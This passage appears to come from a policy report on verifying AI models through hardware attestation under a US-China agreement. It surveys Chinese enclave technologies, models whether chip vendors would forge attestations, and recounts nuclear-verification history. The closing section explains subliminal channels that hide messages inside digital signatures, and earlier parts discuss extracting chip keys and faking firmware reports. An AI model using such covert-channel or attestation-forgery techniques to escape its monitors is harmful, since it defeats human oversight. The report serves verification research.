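The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip that stores keys and records which software a computer has started. An industry group founded mainly by American companies publishes the TPM standard. Early versions used American algorithms, and Chinese rules restricted foreign encryption. In 2007 China published a specification for its own version, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM).

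The TCM does much the same job with China's national algorithms, using SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. China's 2023 revision of the specification still uses all three.

The TCM also has separate certificates for signing and encryption. In China's usual version of this arrangement, an outside key management centre generates the encryption key and keeps a copy, while the signing key stays with its owner. The centre couldn't use its copy to forge an attestation, but it could read any secret questions that American inspectors encrypted with such a key.

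Shen Changxiang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is the best-known advocate of going beyond the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). *The Strategy of TC 3.0* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) divides the history of trusted computing into three stages. Trusted Computing 1.0 protected computers against breakdowns with measures such as backup equipment. Version 2.0 added the TPM, which Shen considers too passive because it depends on the computer it is supposed to protect. In version 3.0, a separate trusted system runs alongside the computer, checks it continuously and intervenes when something is wrong. Shen compares this to an immune system that can tell "self" from "non-self".

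Shen and colleagues also complain that the foundations of China's computer security are "not controllable", and they want Chinese cryptography and Chinese-controlled chips underneath everything else. An industry alliance formed in 2014 to promote the programme had more than 180 members by 2016. The national power grid's dispatching system was an early user.

This second argument has become official policy. Chinese policy calls for an "autonomous and controllable" root of trust in processors with enclaves, according to a white paper by OpenAnolis, a Chinese open-source community whose founders include Alibaba Cloud, Arm and Intel. *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists supply-chain risk among five main challenges for AI computing and recommends strengthening China's control over the whole industry chain.

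### A module that starts before the processor

The main hardware in Trusted Computing 3.0 is the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM). Unlike a TPM, which receives measurements from software on the main processor, a TPCM starts before that processor and takes the measurements itself.

Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes a version for servers with the company's Kunpeng processors. Huawei puts the TPCM inside the baseboard management controller, the server's remote management chip. It works like this:

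1. When the power comes on, the management controller starts before the main processor. Permanent code in the controller begins the checks.
2. The TPCM measures the start-up firmware and the boot loader, using a separate TCM chip for the cryptography.
3. It compares the results with approved values before the main processor can run anything.
4. Once the server is running, an agent in the operating system keeps sending the TPCM information about programs and drivers.
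5. If something doesn't match, the TPCM can stop the program, disable a processor core or restart the server.

Trusted Computing 3.0 gains a security advantage by checking start-up software before the main processor cores run. Huawei says this closes a gap of hundreds of milliseconds in which an attacker could tamper with the firmware. But the design is less distinctive than its name suggests, since AMD's Secure Processor also checks start-up software before the main cores run.

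The immune system comparison also overstates the protection a TPCM provides. Shen and colleagues claim that recognising "non-self" stops attackers from exploiting vulnerabilities. A TPCM can recognise an unapproved program, but an approved program with a flaw still passes the check because its hash is on the approved list, so the check does not stop attackers from exploiting the flaw.

A TPCM checks which software is running but, unlike an enclave, doesn't encrypt memory, so an engineer with enough access could still read an inspector's questions. A TPCM could support an enclave by giving inspectors more evidence about the rest of the server.

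The TPCM would look to a foreign inspector much like the management processors that have made people suspicious of Intel and AMD. China can reasonably prefer a processor that a Chinese company controls, but this gives the United States no reason to trust it. Shen's design for cloud computing also has a trusted third party monitor the system. Shen and colleagues suggest that a government department could play this role, but in an inspection of a Chinese model, that department would belong to the host state.

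According to sec-certs, a database of security certificates, the Dutch certification scheme approved one version of Huawei's management controller in 2022. The approval is some evidence of outside testing, but it doesn't show that the testers examined the trusted platform control module (TPCM).

### Hygon's CSV

Hygon probably has the most complete Chinese enclave for AI because it makes both server processors and AI accelerators. Its enclave technology, China Secure Virtualization (CSV), protects a whole virtual machine, as AMD's does.

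CSV resembles AMD's SEV because Hygon's first processor came from a design that AMD licensed in 2016 to joint ventures with Chinese partners. Hygon now says it does all its own design work, but CSV still overlaps with SEV. In openEuler's *Add HGSC_CERT_IMPORT ioctl interface for Hygon CPUs*, a 2024 change to a Chinese version of Linux, Hygon's code passes any command that CSV shares with SEV to the existing SEV driver. OpenAnolis tells users to confirm that CSV is on by looking for the message "sev enabled".

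Hygon has added protections to CSV in roughly the same order as AMD added them to its own technology. The first version encrypted a virtual machine's memory, the second also encrypted the contents of its processor registers, and the third, CSV3, uses hardware to block outside access to the virtual machine's private memory. Hygon is still adding to CSV3. *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest* (2024), a request from a Hygon developer, proposed adding attestation for CSV3 to one Chinese Linux kernel. Another request, *Support CSV3 RTMR and ATTESTATION that includes RTMR* (2025), proposed measuring software that a virtual machine loads after it has started.

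Hygon holds the root key. Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0*, a library for checking CSV reports, includes the Hygon Root Key's certificate, which Hygon distributes from its website. The root key certifies a Hygon Signing Key, which certifies a Chip Endorsement Key for each chip. The chip's key certifies another key, which signs the report. Hygon uses SM2 for the signatures and SM3 for the hashes.

An inspector can download a chip's certificates using only its identity number. AMD has to create a different certificate for every combination of firmware versions, so it almost certainly keeps each chip's secret. Hygon seems to need only one certificate per chip, so it could store the certificate and delete the secret, if it ever had it. It is unclear whether Hygon does this.

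The one key on each chip apparently doesn't change when Hygon updates the firmware, so someone who extracted it through a flaw in old firmware could keep signing reports that list the chip's firmware as up to date. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* demonstrated this problem in AMD's early SEV, the technology CSV came from. That doesn't prove CSV has the same flaw, but an inspecting state should ask Hygon how CSV prevents this attack.

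The reports contain a measurement of the virtual machine's initial software, the inspector's random number and, in the newer format, further measurements taken while the machine runs. OpenAnolis provides a script that calculates the expected initial measurement from the firmware, kernel and other start-up files, so inspectors could check that measurement themselves. But the newer format gives only a build number for the firmware on Hygon's security processor, and the older format omits it. As with AMD, inspectors would have to trust Hygon about what that build contains.

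Hygon could probably also refuse service. CSV doesn't work until the owner imports a certificate that Hygon calls the basis of the chip's security functions. A Hygon developer couldn't start a protected virtual machine until the certificate was imported.

Hygon's accelerators, which it calls DCUs, can also attest. Hygon's library collects a signed report from every DCU in a server and follows the same certificate chain to the same root. A signed report doesn't by itself mean that a DCU keeps a model's weights secret, but Hygon said in April 2026 that both its processors and its DCUs support confidential computing, according to GMT8Press' *HaiGuang Information releases the annual version of DCU software stack* (2026).

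These are commercial products with large customers. Hygon's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), gives revenue of 14.4 billion yuan (about $2 billion) for 2025, up 57% from 2024. DCU customers include China's tax and customs authorities and several state-owned banks. Other companies make, package and test the chips for Hygon, so an inspecting state would also want to know which company installs the keys.

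### Adding another certificate authority

Some Chinese users of CSV can already partly reduce their reliance on one vendor. CNCF (2025), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, describes a system in production on Hygon's processors that combines the chip's attestation with one from a physical TPM. A separate certificate authority, which could be independent of Hygon, certifies the physical TPM's key. A virtual TPM inside the protected machine uses the physical TPM to get a certificate for its own key, then signs a report of the software that has started.

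If a treaty adopted this system and the United States helped to run the extra authority, Hygon couldn't pass off a fictitious chip as real by itself, because the chip would have no certified TPM. The physical TPM is also cheap and easy to replace. But the virtual TPM keeps its key in memory that Hygon's security processor protects, and malicious Hygon firmware might read that key and use it to sign anything. The extra authority would therefore help much more against fictitious chips than against firmware that misreports.

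### Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend

Huawei sells Kunpeng, a family of server processors based on Arm's designs, and Ascend, its line of AI chips.

Most Arm processors have TrustZone, which separates a "secure world" from ordinary software. TrustZone suits phones better than clouds, because the machine normally reserves the secure memory when it starts. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture can protect virtual machines created later, but it needs new hardware. *virtCCA* (2023) describes how to provide a similar service on processors that have only TrustZone. A protected module holds the platform's attestation key, which the rest of the firmware can't read. This key signs a report that includes a hash of a second key, which signs reports about individual virtual machines.

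Owners of Huawei's Kunpeng processors can already use confidential virtual machines. Huawei's product guide explains how to send one a random 64-byte number and get back an attestation report and the device's certificate. An inspector would depend on Huawei for both the certificate and the firmware.

Huawei Cloud offers a separate enclave service called QingTian. Its own certificate authority signs the attestations, according to Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification* (2025). The measurements listed in Huawei Cloud's *Cryptographic Attestation* identify the customer's program, its signer's certificate, the server instance and an account role, but not the firmware beneath the program. That may be enough for ordinary customers, but in a treaty check Huawei would be both running the machine and vouching for it, much as Google did in the 2026 trial.

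Huawei's researchers have published a more ambitious design for the AI chips. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), from Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, assumes that the model's owner, the data's owner and the data centre's operator all distrust one another. A treaty check would be similar, since the host state would own the model and run the data centre, while the inspecting state would own the questions put to the model.

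Ascend-CC requires inspectors to trust only the AI chip, whereas Nvidia's H100 also requires them to trust an Intel or AMD processor. The chip starts with firmware signed by the manufacturer, then establishes encryption keys with the model's owner and the data's owner, who send it encrypted files. Before decrypting them, it blocks the main processor from the memory the chip will use. It also checks the list of operations that make up the model, because a dishonest operator could otherwise add an instruction to copy the weights out. The chip encrypts the answer before restoring the main processor's access.

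The researchers built this on an Ascend 910A by changing its firmware, driver and other supporting software, but not the hardware. It slowed a small language model by 0.91% and one with 8 billion parameters by 0.028%. These tests don't show that the protection would survive an attack. Dhar and colleagues leave out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from clues such as timing or power use, and a host state would have ample opportunity to try them. The prototype also shows how much Huawei can change the way an existing chip works without altering the hardware.

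Ascend-CC was a research prototype for earlier chips. In July 2026, Huawei exhibited a system of 1,024 newer Ascend 950 chips that work together as one computer (Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*). The exhibition was about computing power, so it doesn't show whether these chips have an enclave. An enclave for a model spread over that many chips would also have to protect the connections between them.

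### Phytium, HyperEnclave and Penglai

Phytium makes Arm-based processors for servers and PCs, and its published security architecture covers trusted start-up, encryption with the national algorithms and a trusted execution environment. The chips grew out of work at China's National University of Defense Technology, which wouldn't reassure an American inspector. *基于 TEE 的主动可信 TPM/TCM 设计与实现* (Dong, Ding et al., 2020), written mostly by researchers from the same university, presents a TCM that runs inside TrustZone on its own processor core, where it can monitor the rest of the system and intervene. This is a research design for Arm processors in general, so an inspector can't learn from it who holds the root key in Phytium's products.

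HyperEnclave, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, is designed to avoid depending on one processor vendor. It uses the ordinary virtualization features of commercial processors and a small hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. *HyperEnclave* (2022) reports that programs written for Intel's SGX needed little or no change to run on the system, and that Ant already used it internally on AMD servers. The developers have since released the code.

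HyperEnclave's root of trust is a TPM, so inspectors would rely on whoever certified the TPM instead of on Intel or AMD. They could also read the hypervisor's code. But the processor vendor's firmware still has more privilege than the hypervisor, so a dishonest vendor might read the enclave's memory even though it couldn't sign the attestation. A separate TPM chip also can't verify the messages it receives from the main processor, and an engineer with access to the circuit board might tamper with them.

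Penglai, a research enclave from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is more open. It is built for RISC-V, a processor instruction set that anyone can use without a licence, and the code for its secure monitor, the small program that separates the enclaves, is public. But the full version of Penglai needs special hardware, and the chip's maker would still decide how to create and certify the keys. Researchers have also used Penglai in sNPU, a design for AI accelerators. According to a comparison by Dhar and colleagues, sNPU has a hardware root of trust but no remote attestation, so a foreign inspector couldn't check it from a distance.

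| | Status | Who holds the root key? | Signing algorithm | Does it cover AI chips? | Testing or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon CSV | On sale | Hygon | SM2 | Yes, DCUs can attest | Researchers broke the early AMD technology it came from |
| Kunpeng virtual machines | On sale | Huawei | Unclear | Unclear | Dutch certificate for a management controller, not the enclave |
| Huawei Cloud QingTian | On sale | Huawei Cloud | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
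| Ascend-CC | Research prototype | Huawei, as the chip's maker | Unclear | Yes | Tests by its designers |
| Phytium | Security features on sale | Unclear | Supports SM2 | Unclear | Unclear |
| HyperEnclave | In use at Ant | Whoever certifies the TPM | Depends on the TPM | No | Public code |
| Penglai | Research project | Whoever makes the chip | Depends on the version | Only in a research design | Public code |

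### What the United States would have to believe

Suppose the United States is inspecting a Chinese model on a server with Hygon processors and DCUs. Every signature is valid, all the way up to Hygon's root key. For this to count as evidence, American officials would have to believe that:

- Hygon has certified only keys that are inside genuine chips.
- Nobody has a copy of this chip's key, including Hygon, the factory and China's intelligence agencies.
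- The firmware does what Hygon says it does.
- The Chinese government has not made Hygon break any of these promises.

The United States could collect some evidence about the first three. Inspectors could visit the data centre and check that certified chips exist, and American laboratories could take sample chips apart. AMD's engineers also know the design that Hygon started from, which gives the United States a head start it wouldn't have with Huawei. But Hygon has changed the design over several generations, and studying a sample doesn't prove that the chip in the data centre is identical to the sample.

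The last belief is the hardest to justify. Read broadly, Chinese law would require Hygon to help an intelligence agency and keep that help secret, and inspectors have no technical way to detect a secret order. Hygon alone could falsify the reports of both the processor and the accelerator. This isn't much worse than the American arrangement, where a false report from either Intel or Nvidia would also invalidate a check, but fewer people would need to know about the falsification.

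Britain had access to Huawei's telecoms equipment but had trouble matching the source code to the software in use. An American team with as much access to Kunpeng or Ascend firmware should expect the same problem. Without that access, it would have to rely almost entirely on Huawei's assurances.

### What a shared algorithm would settle

The two countries could agree on algorithms fairly easily. In April 2019 a Hygon engineer, Hao Feng, proposed adding CSV's Chinese cryptography to Linux. Paolo Bonzini, who maintains Linux's virtualization software, doubted that it was secure and noted that people had once found PKZIP's weak encryption useful too. Feng replied in *Add Hygon SEV support* (2019) that SM2 was an international ISO/IEC standard as well as a Chinese one.

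ISO's standardisation of SM2 should give only some confidence in it, since ISO also standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with the suspected NSA backdoor. Better evidence is that SM2 is public, so any cryptographer can attack it, and nobody has published a practical way to forge its signatures. TPM 2.0, the current international standard, allows the Chinese algorithms alongside Western ones. If doubts remained, a chip could sign each report twice, once with SM2 and once with an algorithm the Americans preferred.

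SM2 uses the same kind of multiplication on an elliptic curve as Dual_EC_DRBG. A chip has a secret number d and publishes the point P = dG, where G is a point that everyone knows. To sign a report, it computes a hash e of the report and the signer's identity, and picks a new random number k. With x() again meaning the first coordinate of a point, the signature is two numbers:

r = e + x(kG)

s = (k − rd) ÷ (1 + d)

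The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, like hours on a clock. The inspector doesn't know d or k, but can calculate:

sG + (r + s)P = kG

The inspector then adds e to the first coordinate of the result and checks that the total is r.

The same calculation works with small ordinary numbers that wrap around at 101. Let G = 1 and d = 4, so P = 4. If e = 30 and k = 20, then r = 50. The value of s is (20 − 200) ÷ 5 = −36, which wraps around to 65. The inspector calculates 65 + 115 × 4 = 525, which wraps around to 20. Adding e gives 30 + 20 = 50, which matches r. With numbers this small, anyone could work out d from P, but a real curve prevents this.

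American inspectors could run this check with their own program, without trusting any Chinese software. A valid signature would show only that whoever signed the report knew the private key, d. The result would be the same whether d was locked inside a chip in the data centre or copied onto a laptop at the Ministry of State Security.

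## Whether fear of losing customers keeps chip vendors honest

An inspector can't learn from a signature whether the vendor has kept its keys safe. The inspector might believe it anyway, because a vendor caught forging attestations could lose its customers. The full argument goes:

1. Vendors earn most of their revenue from customers who need to trust them.
2. If a vendor helped its home government cheat, somebody would probably expose it.
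3. Exposure would cost the vendor more than any government could offer.
4. The vendor will therefore refuse to help, or at least resist.

Nvidia made a version of this argument in August 2025, when it warned that backdoors would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", according to Reuters' *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification*. CSIS expects built-in controls to drive buyers towards suppliers they consider neutral. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying F-35 fighters partly because of US control over the aircraft's software.

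A vendor that cares only about money refuses when:

p × L > B + C

Here p is the chance of exposure, L is the loss from exposure, B is the reward for helping and C is the penalty for refusing.

### Nvidia's numbers

In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion. Customers headquartered in the United States accounted for $60.1 billion of this, those in Taiwan for $27.0 billion, those in China and Hong Kong for $7.9 billion, and those elsewhere for $1.3 billion. In the following quarter, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about two thirds of it operating profit.

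These figures weaken the first premise. All of Nvidia's customers need its chips to be secure, but 62% of its revenue comes from American companies, which would have little reason to stop buying if Nvidia helped the US government deceive China. The split is only a rough guide, since chips may end up in a different country from the customer's headquarters. Many of the Taiwanese customers are probably manufacturers building servers for American cloud companies, which in turn have foreign customers.

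To estimate L, assume that the July quarter was typical, that customers who leave stay away for three years (12 quarters), and that two thirds of the lost revenue would have been profit. If every Chinese customer left:

L = $7.9 billion × 12 × 2/3 ≈ $63 billion

The calculation also assumes that the government offers no reward (B = 0) and that C is $5.5 billion, the amount Nvidia expected to lose when the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip in April 2025. The mildest reaction in the table uses the 18% fall in Chinese orders that the American network company Cisco reported in late 2013, and assumes the fall lasts a year.

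| Assumed reaction | L | p × L if p = 1% | p × L if p = 10% | p × L if p = 50% | Nvidia refuses if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders fall 18% for a year | $3.8bn | $0.04bn | $0.4bn | $1.9bn | Never refuses |
| All Chinese customers leave for three years | $63bn | $0.6bn | $6.3bn | $32bn | 9% |
| Half of all foreign customers leave for three years | $145bn | $1.4bn | $14bn | $72bn | 4% |

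With a 1% chance of exposure, Nvidia would comply whatever its customers did. With a 10% chance, it would refuse if it expected to lose all its Chinese customers or half its foreign ones.

But the penalty in a serious dispute would probably be higher than $5.5 billion. If the US government stopped all of Nvidia's foreign sales for a year, the company would lose about $96 billion in profit on the same assumptions. The risk of losing its Chinese customers would then never justify refusing, and even the risk of losing half its foreign customers would justify it only if the chance of exposure were above 67%.

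Washington may not have to threaten anything so drastic. Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. A Beijing analyst quoted in Tao and Chi's *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (2026) thinks Nvidia's new national security committee may lead the company to restrict itself.

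### How much Nvidia still has to lose in China

The $63 billion is probably too high, because Nvidia has already lost much of its business in China. Chinese customers provided 19% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 and 9% the year after, according to figures in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. By the July 2026 quarter the share was about 8%.

Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted sales of the H200s that Washington had licensed. Its August forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, and it has since halted shipments of licensed chips there (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Nvidia still sells Chinese companies other products, such as gaming chips, but it has already lost its data-centre customers there, so fear of losing them can't keep it honest.

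Nvidia might hope to win back its Chinese customers. According to VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls, Jensen Huang estimated in November 2025 that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year. On the assumptions above, three years of sales at that level would bring in $100 billion in profit. The prospect gives Nvidia a reason to stay trustworthy only if it believes both governments would let it compete.

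A shortage of chips also reduces the cost of losing customers. Nvidia reported supply constraints in the July quarter, so it could have sold many of the chips a departing customer would have bought to other buyers. In a downturn, the loss could be larger than the table suggests, because Nvidia has committed to $279 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity and might have to pay for some of it without having buyers for the chips.

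### What exposure has cost other companies

Crypto AG's customers were governments whose secrets depended on its machines, so they had more reason to leave than most customers would. Some did leave after the scandals of the 1990s. But even Iran, which had jailed one of the company's salesmen, started buying again almost immediately, according to the CIA history that Miller obtained. Exposure did hurt Crypto AG, but the US government covered the loss. The same history says that by the mid-1990s the company would have gone out of business without American money.

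RSA suffered much less. After the NSA's $10 million payment to the company became public in December 2013, several speakers withdrew from RSA's annual conference, but the conference still had record attendance, and RSA's revenue stayed at about $1 billion the next year. The payment was small for the company as a whole, but Reuters reported that it was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the year before the deal. A manager who signs such a deal may weigh the division's budget against a loss that others would bear.

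Juniper's total revenue rose slightly in 2016, the year after it revealed the unauthorised code in its firewalls. Sales of its security products fell by roughly a quarter that year, but they had already been falling as customers replaced older models. Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought the company in 2025 for about $14 billion.

Cisco lost business even though there was no evidence that it had helped the NSA. In November 2013, five months after Edward Snowden's first leaks, it reported an 18% fall in Chinese orders, and orders kept falling into 2015. Reuters found that a Chinese government purchasing list included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. The leaks were probably only part of the reason, since China also wanted its agencies to buy from Chinese companies. Cisco's worldwide revenue fell from $48.6 billion to $47.1 billion in the 2014 financial year, then rose to $49.2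 billion.

American cloud companies looked even more vulnerable, because Snowden's documents described the NSA collecting data from them. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that they would lose between $22 billion and $35 billion over three years. An analyst at the research company Forrester thought the losses could reach $180 billion. Some customers left, including the German government, which ended a contract with the American phone company Verizon. But Amazon's cloud revenue grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016.

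Amazon might have grown faster without the leaks, so its growth doesn't refute the lower estimate, but it does make a mass departure hard to believe. A mass departure also doesn't fit later figures from the market research company Synergy Research Group, which show European providers' share of their own cloud market falling from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Many Europeans worried about American surveillance and bought American services anyway, because they didn't think the alternatives were good enough.

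Certificate companies have suffered much more than chip vendors for losing trust. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of the discovery of its false certificates. In 2017 Google announced that its Chrome browser would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers, because Symantec had issued a series of them improperly. Symantec sold its certificate business that year. A website can buy a certificate from another company in minutes, and a few browser makers can put an issuer out of business by rejecting its certificates. Nobody has that power over Nvidia, and a data centre can't quickly replace 10,000 GPUs.

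### When honesty doesn't save a vendor

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, has denied helping Russian intelligence, and nobody has publicly proved that it did. The US government banned its products from federal networks in 2017. Kaspersky moved many customers' data to Switzerland and let outsiders inspect its source code, but the government banned all US sales of its software in 2024. Kaspersky's North American sales fell by about a quarter in 2018, but its worldwide revenue rose 4% that year and reached a record $822 million in 2024.

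Huawei also lost customers without public proof of a backdoor. British reviewers found no sign of one in its telecoms equipment, but Britain ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, mostly because American sanctions cut off its supply of chips and it sold its Honor phone business. By 2024 revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan.

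Foreign governments seem to have punished Kaspersky, Huawei and Cisco at least partly for their nationality. This weakens the reputation argument, because a vendor has less reason to behave well if it will lose the same customers either way. L should therefore include only the customers the vendor would keep by being honest. If Nvidia believed there was an 80% chance of losing its remaining Chinese customers whatever it did, the $63 billion would shrink to about $13 billion. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss would be about $1.3 billion.

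### Who might talk

The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose that each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the secret in any year. This rate is only an assumption. If 200 people know about a backdoor for five years, the chance that at least one talks is:

1 − 0.999^(200 × 5) ≈ 63%

If three people know about a false certificate for the same time, it is:

1 − 0.999^(3 × 5) ≈ 1.5%

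If L is $63 billion, Nvidia's expected loss is about $40 billion from building the backdoor and about $0.9 billion from signing the certificate. If C is $5.5 billion, which is between these two losses, Nvidia would refuse to build the backdoor but agree to sign the certificate.

The certificate result is sensitive to the assumed leak rate. If the rate were 1 in 100, three people would have a 14% chance of exposing the secret, and Nvidia would refuse to sign in this case too. Nobody knows the real rate, and it must vary a lot between a loyal executive and an engineer who thinks the order is wrong.

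Defenders of the reputation argument can fairly reply that many employees of chip companies might object to deceiving customers. Crypto AG's engineers kept fixing weaknesses that their managers wanted left in the machines. Nvidia's staff come from many countries, and about 6,200 of them work in Israel. A government would find it hard to change every chip using only Americans with security clearances. But it could have just three people issue a false certificate, and choose them because they were unlikely to talk.

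Exposure can take decades, which also protects the people who agree to help. The full story of Crypto AG took 50 years to come out. If a company discounts future losses at 10% a year, a certain loss of $63 billion in 50 years matters to it as much as a loss of about $0.5 billion today. The executives who made the decision would almost certainly have retired before the loss came.

### Leaving nothing to hand over

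A vendor's concern for its reputation may do more good when it designs a chip than when it receives a government order. A vendor that no longer has a key can't surrender it, so it doesn't have to choose between its customers and its government. In September 2014, fifteen months after Snowden's first leaks, Apple released iPhone software with encryption that it said it couldn't bypass even with a warrant. Its customers' fear of surveillance gave it a commercial reason to do this. Intel says it deletes its copies of the Root Seal Keys, and it has a similar reason to do so.

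Deleting keys works best against theft of device keys, but a vendor still needs its firmware signing key to repair flaws. A government can demand that the vendor use that key. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI asked Apple for specially signed software because Apple could no longer unlock phones itself. A vendor also gains little commercially from deleting a key if customers can't check that it has done so.

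### Which cheating reputation deters

The reputation argument is convincing for a backdoor in every chip. Many employees would have to know about it, laboratories in dozens of countries could examine the chips, and an intruder who found the backdoor could use it against American customers too. L therefore also includes the 62% of Nvidia's revenue that comes from American companies. If just a tenth of its customers left for three years, Nvidia would lose about $77 billion in profit.

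Fear of losing customers is a weaker deterrent against altering the firmware on one machine, but it still has some effect. Fewer people would know about the change, but a captured copy would carry the vendor's signature, and the vendor would have to explain it to every customer. Reputation does very little to stop a vendor from refusing service, because the vendor can refuse openly and blame the law. Nvidia obeyed the export restriction on its H20 chip, and its other customers did not leave.

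Fear of losing customers is least likely to prevent a single false certificate or a single use of a copied device key. A handful of people could arrange either, and only the inspecting state would suffer directly. If the forgery were discovered, the vendor could say the key had been stolen, and many customers would forgive that. Microsoft's revenue rose 16% in the financial year after the 2023 email intrusion. Concern for its reputation gives a vendor good reason to guard its keys, but it can't deter a thief or an employee who takes a bribe.

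Fear of losing customers gives an American inspector even less reason to trust a Chinese vendor such as Hygon. Hygon's government and state-owned customers already answer to Beijing and are unlikely to buy fewer processors if Hygon deceives the United States.

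## How nuclear inspectors came to trust equipment they did not control

A state that can't rely on a vendor's reputation has to look for reassurance in the equipment itself. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this problem for decades, because an arms control inspector may have to trust a device that the other side built, stored or last handled. The laboratories found good ways to protect data sent out of a rival's territory. They had much less success with devices for confirming that a warhead is real, and no treaty has yet relied on one.

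### Two fears about one detector

Suppose the United States agrees to dismantle some warheads and Russia sends inspectors to check that a sealed container holds a warhead rather than a dummy. Plutonium and uranium give off radiation, so a detector could recognise the warhead through the container. But a full record of that radiation would also help Russia work out how the warhead is built.

Since the early 1990s, the usual answer has been an information barrier, a detector that processes the secret measurement internally and shows only a pass or a fail. Both states have to trust the same detector. The host state uses *equipment certification* to check that it is safe and won't leak the host's secrets. The inspecting state uses *equipment authentication* to check that it works as declared and gives true results.

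Inspectors fear that a state that owns the weapon, builds the equipment and controls the room can make "a machine that always gives you a green light", as Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist who designs inspection systems, puts it in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). In a story reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Glaser describes Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s and were shown a detector's green light instead of the secret components. One of them replied that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

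Either fear alone would be fairly easy to deal with. If only the host state were worried, it could build the box, keep it and destroy it afterwards. If only the inspecting state were worried, it could bring its own box and take it home. Together, the two fears make both states want to be the last to handle the box. The host state wants to examine it just before it goes near a warhead, which is also the best moment to rig it. The inspecting state wants to examine it just after the measurement, when its memory may contain secrets.

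An enclave has to meet the same two demands, but in the nuclear case the two states could at least agree on who would build the equipment.

### Signing the data from a borehole

In the early 1970s, the United States wanted to put seismometers in boreholes in the Soviet Union to detect secret nuclear tests. Nobody would guard the stations, and the data would pass through Soviet hands. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on the problem. His paper *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* explains that the Americans needed proof that nobody had replaced the record of an explosion with data from a quiet day. The Soviets needed to read everything the stations sent, to make sure the Americans were not using them to send out other information.

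Encryption would have satisfied the Americans but not the Soviets. In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise:

1. The station calculates a short code from a whole block of data and encrypts the code with a secret key.
2. It sends the data unencrypted with the code attached, so the Soviets can read the data immediately.
3. The Americans, who have the same key, calculate the code themselves and check that it matches.
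4. They then give the Soviets the key, so that the Soviets can confirm that the code hid nothing.
5. The station uses a new key for the next block.

The Soviets had to trust the Americans between steps 2 and 4. With short blocks of data, that period was little longer than a satellite signal's round trip, but some risk always remained.

Public-key cryptography, which became widely known a few years later, removed the wait. The Americans could keep a secret signing key in the borehole, in a package that would destroy the key if anyone tampered with it, and give the Soviets the matching public key. The Soviets could then check each message before releasing it.

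This created a different problem, because the Americans also knew the signing key. If the station recorded an illegal test, the Soviets could say that the Americans had forged the data, and nobody could prove otherwise. The United States could still respond by itself, for example by resuming its own tests, but it would have trouble convincing the United Nations.

Simmons's group considered combining secrets from all the parties into one key, but they would still have had to agree whose machine to trust with it. They decided instead that the host state, the inspecting state and a third party would each build their own signing device. The data would go through all three in turn, and everyone would have all the public keys. If the Soviets published their own secret key to discredit the data, the other two signatures would still authenticate it.

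According to *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, each party then has to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties conspire. The paper calls this a complete technical solution, but it assumes that the sensor can be trusted and that cheats can tamper only with the data. That assumption is reasonable for a seismometer that the inspecting state built and sealed in a borehole.

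Later test-ban monitoring adopted the basic idea. In 1996 *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, another Sandia report, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* explains that a station in the International Monitoring System, the network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, must provide authenticated data to be certified. Engineers had already shown that data authentication worked for seismic stations and for stations that detect very low-frequency sound.

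### How a signature can hide a message

Simmons also found a flaw in this kind of scheme. The Soviets could read the data, but the signature itself might contain a second message. He called this a subliminal channel.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, starts with a channel that carries a single bit. The station secretly has two signing keys, and the same public key verifies signatures from both. The host state checks a signature, finds the correct data and sees nothing wrong. The intended receiver works out which key the station used and reads one key as a 0 and the other as a 1.

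A signature method invented by Taher ElGamal leaves room for much more. The signer has a secret number u, and everyone knows a prime number p and another number w. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r and calculates x and y so that:

x = w^r

m = ux + ry

The arithmetic wraps around, at p in the first line and at p − 1 in the second. The signature is x and y. If the signer uses a hidden message as r instead of a random number, anyone who knows u can recover it:

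r = (m − ux) ÷ y

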